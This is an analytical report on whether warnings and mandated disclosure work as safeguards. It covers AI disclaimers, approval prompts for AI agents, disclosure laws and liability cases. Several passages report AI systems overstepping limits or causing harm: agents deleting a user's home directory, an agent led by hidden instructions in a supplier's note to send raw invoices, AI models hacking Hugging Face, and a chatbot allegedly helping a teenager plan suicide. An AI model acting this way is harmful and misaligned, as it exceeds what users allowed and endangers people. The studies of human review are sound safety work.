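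Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately tended to use fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This gives some support to the defence a developer could make of the decline, that better models need fewer disclaimers. But newer models may simply be both more accurate and less inclined to add disclaimers, without one causing the other. The defence would be more convincing if models kept disclaimers where an error would do the most damage. They did this to some extent with images, using disclaimers more often in high-risk cases. On the written questions, only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety included one.

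Accuracy also affects how much people trust a model. Suppose an old model is wrong 20% of the time and users act on 30% of its answers, right or wrong, without checking. Users then act on a wrong answer for six questions in every 100. If a new model is wrong 5% of the time but users act on 90% of its answers without checking, the figure is 4.5. The new model is safer per question but causes more harm in total if people ask it twice as many questions. The old disclaimers might not have prevented much of this harm, since general notices about AI errors had weak effects in experiments.

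### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents can run commands, edit files and send messages for a user. Their usual warning is a prompt asking the user to approve the next action, such as deleting a folder. This is stronger than a disclaimer because the agent waits for an answer, but it achieves nothing if the user clicks "yes" without reading or has turned the prompts off.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example in "YOLO mode", which allows everything without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. Some reports involved both problems.

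A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Agents also make mistakes that are easy to miss in a line of code. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's whole home directory, which "~" also stands for. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, counting only cases where they could tell whether the victim was able to recover.

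The 40% is probably too high for accidents in general, because someone who loses years of personal documents is more likely to post about it than someone who restores a file in a minute. The public reports also can't be used to estimate how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble. The software that connects the model to the computer contributed to 218 reports, more than users did, and the model's own errors contributed to 168.

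Still, other evidence suggests that people get worse at reviewing as prompts pile up, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

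A better test is whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests habituation. The testers may have been less careful than usual because their own files weren't at stake, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, most dangerous commands would still get through.

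Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate their own diligence in surveys. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

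About three-quarters of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous command looks like an ordinary one. Salerno and colleagues also warn developers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since users may just be tired or in a hurry. An agent that learned from those approvals would ask less and less often.

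### Prompts that state the consequence

Poorly designed prompts are partly to blame, and the same users might make better decisions with better ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, a review of agent approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not see into or control much.

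In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to what the agent did earlier.

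Each volunteer used one of four prompts and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
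| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but this estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, stating the consequence made no difference, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. Only 20 people used each version, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

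Real users would see far fewer dangerous requests than the volunteers did. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and people otherwise behaved as the volunteers did, replacing the short description with the stated consequence would stop about 0.3 more dangerous requests for every 1,000 requests shown, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. That is roughly 190 needless refusals for each extra dangerous request stopped, plus nearly five hours of additional reading per 1,000 requests. This would be worthwhile if the dangerous request would wipe out a company's only copy of its records, but clearly not if it would overwrite a draft. In practice, people would probably also become less attentive when nearly every request was harmless.

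Users could instead decide in advance which kinds of consequence they will accept. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this approach with having users approve every action and with an automated reviewer that referred only some actions to them. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. According to Salerno and colleagues, the users' own rules blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond the assigned task, than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted to decide, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

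It may make more sense to interrupt users only for actions that nobody can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labelling an agent's actions in advance by whether someone could restore the original state exactly, compensate for the effect, recover only with difficulty, or not recover at all. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies a similar idea to the user's screen. Its "undo" window marks steps the agent cannot reverse, such as a completed payment, so that the user does not assume everything can be rolled back. If an agent sends a notification by mistake, it can send a cancellation, but the recipient has still read the first message.

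The labels have to be accurate, which is difficult. A label reading "can be restored" may make matters worse if the backup it relies on does not exist. Tests for *Can You Undo It?* found an exception involving Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of their code, and some recovery methods that worked differently in different browsers. The proposal also slightly increased the number of harmless actions that needed approval, and its evaluation did not establish that labelling reduces real-world harm.

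Zhong and colleagues prefer making more actions reversible to asking users to judge them. Their system holds an agent's changes to files in a separate area until the user reviews them, and interrupts only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less input from users than the usual setup and had the same success rate. This is closer to a design change than to a better warning. But it works only for changes to files, and can't reverse an email or payment once the agent has sent it.

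## What happens to companies when disclosure is compulsory

Almost nobody opens a software licence. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring disclosure run into this problem nearly everywhere, and that lawmakers should give up on them. Critics reply that disclosure can make a company behave better even if its customers never read it, because managers, investors, workers and regulators may respond to it. Economists have tested this with natural experiments, in which a rule happens to apply to some companies but not to similar ones. The results are better than the book suggests, but they depended on conditions that mostly do not hold for catastrophic AI risk.

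### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book is about laws that require one party to a transaction to give the other information to help them choose well. They count 49 such documents in a typical American mortgage closing, according to *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of the book. They argue that most people dislike making complicated decisions, that many lack the reading or number skills to use the forms, and that each new form takes attention away from the others. Simpler forms don't help much when the decision itself is complicated. An annual percentage rate reduces a loan to one number, but the borrower still has to decide whether to prefer a smaller monthly payment or less interest overall.

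Bubb found much of this convincing but rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that disclosure can influence people without teaching them anything. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories. He wanted lawmakers to test disclosures one by one and keep those that work. But in *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that people order slightly less from a labelled menu but then eat more between meals because they are still hungry.

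Lauren Willis, who blames the underlying law for these failures, points out in The Regulatory Review that a useless disclosure can itself do harm. It lets legislators pretend to have solved the problem. Customers may also assume that the terms a firm discloses can't be very bad, because savvier shoppers would otherwise have driven the product off the market. The browsing data on software licences suggest that there are far too few such shoppers to do that.

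Margaret Jane Radin, another legal scholar, argued that legislators often require disclosures because of what firms do when they are free to write their own fine print. The abstract of her essay appears in Public Citizen's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar’s & Schneider’s Book on Disclosure*. A borrower who can't understand the compulsory form probably can't understand the lender's contract either, and would still have to deal with that contract if legislators repealed the form.

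Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied in The Regulatory Review that critics had read their claim too broadly. They did not object to companies reporting emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because officials there use the information to enforce rules. They thought the successes of mandated disclosure were few and modest compared with its failures, and they wanted to "deny lawmakers their easy escape from hard problems". Willis would presumably welcome that, since she also wants more direct regulation. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider did not say what should replace the disclosures they would abolish, which leaves Radin's question unanswered.

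On this narrower reading, the book doesn't condemn a law like California's SB 53, under which some of the disclosed information goes to state officials. Illinois's stalled SB 3444 is harder to square with the book. Willis quotes its authors as saying that disclosure alone "should not have legal consequences", and she calls this the key point. SB 3444 would attach a major legal consequence to a document, namely immunity from lawsuits over a mass-casualty disaster.

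In The Regulatory Review, the economist Ginger Jin argued that disclosure can work by changing what sellers do. Once a company has to disclose a hazard, it can no longer claim not to have known about it. When Congress required rollover ratings for SUVs, carmakers measured the risk, improved the measurements over time and adopted industry standards to reduce it. After Medicare, the American public health insurer, posted ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the centres with bad ratings, even though the ratings didn't change how many patients the centres treated. In *Defending Disclosure*, also in The Regulatory Review, Eric Orts of the Wharton School added that having to produce a report can prompt a company to review itself.

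### Water, mines and workplaces

In 1996 Congress required American water utilities to tell customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, those with 501 to 9,999 could publish it in a newspaper, and smaller ones only had to supply it on request. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used these size cutoffs to study 517 systems in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. It estimated that having to mail the report reduced a utility's total violations by 30% to 44%. Jin gives a reduction of 40% to 57% for the more severe health violations.

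Massachusetts had too few utilities in each size group to show whether the mailing itself mattered. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the test with more than 46,000 water systems across the country. They matched utilities on either side of each size limit by their characteristics and past violations. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. The required delivery method made little difference, so the improvement probably didn't depend on people opening their mail.

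Customers could have done little with the information. Nearly all of these utilities are local monopolies, and even a household that switched to bottled water for drinking would barely reduce its water bill. Voters could have complained, but utilities improved by about the same amount whatever their customers' income or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that collecting the data showed managers what was going wrong, which is close to what Orts had in mind. They could not test this because they had no records of what managers changed.

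Some of the improvement may not be real. Earlier research found that some utilities sample their water strategically to avoid detecting a violation, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. States also report only about 76% of health violations to the EPA. A utility can kill more microbes by adding disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer. The researchers ruled out this way of gaming the figures because violations for those by-products did not rise.

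In April 2010 an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government had posted the same records online since 2000, but few people visited the website, so the new rule mostly changed who was likely to see them.

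Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not. After disclosure became mandatory for SEC-registered owners, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at their mines, relative to the others. Each worker also produced less, which added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

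Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Owners had to announce an "imminent danger" order, the most serious kind, within four business days. Their share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around the announcement, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest responsibly. Greater public anger at large listed companies after the disaster is probably not the main explanation, because the two groups of mines had followed similar trends since 2000 and had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that covered both.

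The largest effect comes from workplace inspections. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release for any inspection that led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Under a similar rule in the Southeast that year, a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, received $73,275 in penalties and was in the local newspaper the same day. A workplace with penalties of $39,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $41,000, but only the second gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff.

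After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations and fewer serious accidents. Johnson (2020) calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The paper's 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method. Either number would make press releases an efficient tool for an agency that, even with its state counterparts, inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

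The press releases led nearby employers to improve safety where unions were strong, but had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Johnson argues that employers improved safety to avoid trouble with their workers, which only some workers could cause. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) suggests that the decline of unions and local newspapers could make press releases less effective in future.

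Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly object that only the water reports are the kind of disclosure they attacked. Mine owners were informing investors, and in the OSHA case the government wrote the press releases. But this supports their critics' point that a disclosure law does not have to rely on customers. A more serious limitation is that disclosure didn't replace regulation in any of the three cases. The utilities, mines and workplaces all had to meet legal safety standards or risk penalties from a regulator. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding publicity to existing rules, but don't show what publicity would achieve without them.

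### Restaurant grades and toxic releases

For years the most famous success of mandated disclosure was the hygiene grades displayed in restaurant windows in Los Angeles County, which began grading in January 1998. Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have introduced grades since. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61% of the debates it identified over adopting grades.

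Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20% result, then extended the data from five years to 26. Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, so some of the later drop was probably due to the end of the outbreak. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". After correcting for the outbreak and for a flaw in the statistical model, they found no detectable benefit to health.

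Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They confirmed that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which could explain some of the pattern after 1998 but not a decline that began four years earlier. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the 2003 findings that inspection scores rose and that diners responded to the grades. So the grades may well have made kitchens cleaner without measurably reducing food poisoning.

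Restaurant grades also test the theory that buyers can infer poor quality when a seller discloses nothing. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their grades. According to Jin's essay in The Regulatory Review, only 57.6% of inspections led to a grade online, and 48% of the restaurants that didn't post their grades had earned an A. A diner who assumed that these restaurants had earned less than an A would have been wrong about half the time.

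Toxic pollution reporting has a different weakness. In 1986 Congress required factories to publish their releases of toxic chemicals, and some large companies promised cuts of up to 90% even before the first reports appeared. Reported releases then fell substantially. But a factory has to report a chemical only if it makes, processes or uses more than a set amount, so one that drops just below that threshold disappears from the data even though it may still be releasing nearly as much as before.

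Bennear (2008) estimated in *What do we really know?* that such non-reporting could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. If reported releases fell from 1,000 tonnes to 600, for example, as many as 160 of the missing 400 tonnes might still be going into the environment. The remaining 240 tonnes or more would be a large, real improvement. The limits also distort comparisons between factories. Sorting factories into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could put a factory in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

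### Whether the same conditions hold for catastrophic AI risk

The more convincing successes of compulsory disclosure involved a simple measure and events frequent enough to count. Outsiders could usually check the figures and make a bad result expensive for the company. Water utilities are a partial exception, because they test their own supplies and their customers have little power over them.

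| | Drinking water | Mines | Workplaces | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the disclosure counts | Breaches of legal limits | Citations for safety violations | Violations and penalties | No common unit |
| How often bad events happen | Every year | Every year | Every year | None so far |
| Who checks | The utility, under federal rules | Federal inspectors, two to four times a year or more | Federal inspectors | Mainly the developer and evaluators it hires |
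| Who can make a bad result costly | Regulators | Regulators and investors | Regulators and unionised workers | State attorneys general; perhaps investors, customers or staff |

The EPA sets the contaminant limits that utilities must meet, but AI developers set their own limits, so one company's "low risk" may be another's "moderate". Readers can't easily rank developers or tell whether one has improved since last year.

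The absence of catastrophes makes a disclosure law very hard to evaluate. If disasters happened at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in five years would be about 61% (e^−0.5). Five years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that an industry is safe. Ho and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they planned a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. Hospital admissions for food poisoning varied too much for them to reliably detect even a 20% improvement.

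The mining study has a similar gap. Congress passed the rule because of a disaster, but Christensen and colleagues measured citations and ordinary injuries. There were only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, too few to show whether the rule made them less likely. Fewer injuries may well go with fewer explosions, but a mine could also reduce one without the other. For AI, legislators could count smaller incidents, such as models breaking into outside systems, which are becoming frequent enough for the counts to be useful. These counts would be a good guide to the risk of catastrophe only if the same failures cause both.

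Outside checking is also weaker for AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers, or evaluators they contract to test finished models, are largely responsible for verifying safety. They also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formally compliant procedures. Kierans and colleagues still favour much more documentation, provided it records how a company dealt with a safety problem and not merely that it followed a procedure. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the auditors will mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework.

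Skilled researchers, large customers and investors could penalise an AI company for a bad disclosure. Customers and investors have leverage, and researchers are hard to replace, so they may have the kind of leverage that unions gave workers near a publicised OSHA violator. But in the experiments, such groups learned about a definite failure, such as an unguarded platform or an order to close part of a mine. They would have much less to act on in a summary of test results that ends with "we judge the risk to be acceptable".

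The explanation that Baker and colleagues give for the water results may be the best hope for AI disclosure, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the reports. A developer that has to write down how it would detect a stolen model may discover that it wouldn't. But the EPA decides what a utility must measure, so the utility can't leave out a contaminant because it expects bad news. Supporters of transparency laws have good reasons for not prescribing tests while the science is changing so quickly, though this means giving up one of the things that probably made the water reports work.

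### How AI developers have responded so far

The best-known measure of openness in the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other institutions have published since 2023. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025).

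Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got only 14 points each. Without those two, the average would be about 45, which is still poor. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says neither company shared any information about the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them. It concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry.

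Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own transparency reports for the index. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, among them Anthropic and xAI. But the index also covers matters such as training data and environmental impact, so a company could submit a report and gain points without revealing anything about weapons or loss of control.

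*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides little evidence on whether disclosure laws work, because California had signed SB 53 only about three months earlier. It is more useful as a baseline. It argues that companies lack incentives to be highly transparent and considers how the new laws might change this. If the laws have an effect, scores for transparency about risk should rise in later editions, particularly among companies that disclosed nothing voluntarily.

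Outsiders have also begun to examine the safety documents, as MCNAIR did when it questioned Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, looks at the system as a whole. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and the government verifies what they say. It calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some contributors to the report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the system well but may not be neutral about it.

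The first serious incident exposed a gap in the reporting rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Pho that settling for the narrower version had been a mistake. Anyone who judged the industry by its compulsory incident reports would have missed one of the most important incidents of the year. Bennear found much the same problem with toxic chemicals.

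In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the hack, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

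These are still allegations, and it is too early to call the suit the first enforcement of SB 53. A claim that a company misled the public could rest on older consumer-protection law. The central complaint also seems to be about how OpenAI tested its models rather than about a missing or badly written document. Bonta could start his investigation without a compulsory incident report, but he needed the power to demand evidence and sue the company.

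## Accidents and court cases in which a warning was the safeguard

Unlike a statistical comparison of thousands of workplaces, accident reports and court files can sometimes show how a particular warning failed, because investigators and lawyers piece together what each person knew and did. But these records are a poor guide to how often warnings fail. If a label prevents 99 accidents out of 100, only the one that happens can lead to a report or a lawsuit.

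### A required warning as a legal shield

Congress required a health warning on American cigarette packets in 1965 and strengthened the wording in 1969. The 1969 law also barred states from imposing their own smoking-and-health requirements on advertising for cigarettes that carried the label. Congress wanted one national rule instead of many conflicting ones, much as OpenAI did when it backed Illinois SB 3444.

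Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family argued that Liggett, which made some of her cigarettes, should have warned her more clearly. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the 1969 federal law on cigarette warnings barred this claim for advertising after 1969. The family could still claim that the company had lied, conspired to hide the danger or broken an express promise.

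This shield was narrower than SB 3444's, but it still gave cigarette companies a benefit that did not depend on whether the label worked. If a company printed the warning Congress had chosen, a jury could no longer hold it liable for saying too little about the danger in its later advertising.

The Court reached the opposite conclusion about a drug label in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A physician assistant treating Diana Levine, a professional musician, for a migraine injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan into her arm. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method. Levine argued that it should have told clinicians to use a drip instead, and a Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million.

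Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that federal approval of the label pre-empted, or overrode, Levine's claim under state law. The Court disagreed, because Congress had not written a pre-emption clause for prescription drugs, as it had for cigarettes, and because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. The majority added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their own. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because the law required those makers to copy the brand-name label.

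A frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can improve it at any time, so its position is closer to Wyeth's than to a generic manufacturer's. Under the Court's reasoning, publishing a framework would not by itself defeat a victim's claim. But a legislature can change that with a pre-emption clause, as Congress did for cigarettes. Such a clause in a federal AI law could therefore matter more to victims than the list of documents the law requires.

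In his dissent in *Wyeth*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the physician assistant had disregarded at least six warnings, so it was hard to see why a seventh would have made a difference. He meant this to support Wyeth, but it also casts doubt on the idea that Levine mainly needed a better label. It is a good argument for not relying on a label to keep a patient safe when giving the drug by drip would work as well.

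### Asbestos and the 737 MAX

In some cases, information was the missing safeguard. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but testified that he had never realised it could cause a serious or terminal illness. He died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, before his case came to trial.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Borel's widow against several asbestos manufacturers. The court held them to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products, so a manufacturer could not escape liability by remaining ignorant. In the 1960s, some of the manufacturers had added cautions that inhaling too much asbestos over a long period "may be harmful". The court thought these cautions gave workers no idea of the danger, and that workers were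 entitled to decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

An accurate warning label in 1936 might have saved Borel's life, since he could have chosen another trade. By 1964, when the first cautions appeared, he had been breathing asbestos dust for 28 years. Even a worker who believed the label might have stayed because he needed the job, and Borel testified that respirators were uncomfortable and hard to breathe through. Workers also carried fibres home on their clothes, and some of their relatives fell ill without handling the product. Exposure limits and, later, bans could protect those relatives, but a label on a bag of insulation could not.

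The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of disclosure because pilots received the missing information between two crashes. The aircraft had a flight-control system, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died.

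A different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the previous day. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely, but did not fully record what had happened. The next crew might have survived if they had known.

Within two weeks of the crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines how to respond to the fault, and Boeing had told them that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. So they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Knowing about the fault was not enough to save them, though Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about how far the crew's handling of the aircraft contributed to the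 crash.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, the analysts assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. That is a far higher rate than any warning achieved in the experiments, but the expected number of crashes was still intolerable because so many crews would fly the aircraft for so long.

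After the second crash, regulators grounded the fleet. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once each time they detected a problem, and let pilots overpower it. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. If that group had known the truth before the plane carried passengers, it might have required training for every crew, and its questions might have led other FAA officials to re-examine the design.

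### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla told drivers who used Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Neither of them had bought the Tesla or agreed to rely on McGee's attention.

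At the trial, their lawyers argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to trust the system too much, partly because of how it marketed Autopilot. They also pointed out that drivers could turn Autopilot on when they were not on the highways Tesla had designed it for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. McGee accepted that he had been careless but testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

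In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. The defence law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

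The jury's split of the blame shows that a warning can leave most of it with the user without clearing the manufacturer. But the victims challenged both the design and the warnings, so the verdict doesn't show what a jury would have decided if it had found no fault with the warnings. It also doesn't prove that restricting Autopilot to highways would have prevented the crash, since McGee might have looked for his phone anyway.

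The verdict is also not final. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the appeals court to throw the verdict out, objecting to the size of the punitive award and to what it sees as a new duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in July.

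### Chatbots in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to a page the chatbot linked to, he could not claim after travelling. As Blanchard and colleagues note, the tribunal held the airline liable even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its site, and it rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

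The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website over another. Companies should be careful about relying on a correct page that the customer has to find. But Air Canada cited contract terms that it never produced, so the case doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer beside the answer would have protected the airline. The harm was also small and easy to repair with money.

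Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes separate claims for defective design and failure to warn, so the family could still win on the design claim if the warning claim fails.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler) reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited terms that bar teenagers from using it without a parent's consent. The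 family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (ThePrint).

If the figure of 100 is right, either side could use it. A jury might conclude that OpenAI kept trying to direct him to people who could help. It might also conclude that a message which had failed dozens of times was no longer a safeguard, and that the product should have ended the conversation or alerted somebody. Whatever their legal effect, the terms of use are a weaker argument on safety, because a rule against unsupervised teenagers does little unless the company checks users' ages. After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began alerting parents, who may be able to help, when it detects that a teenager may be in distress.

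Charbel Habib, a father in another of the suits, thinks a warning would have worked. He said his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in April 2026, would never have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He may be right, though nobody can now find out. A warning before a child forms an attachment to a chatbot might well work better than one in the middle of a crisis.

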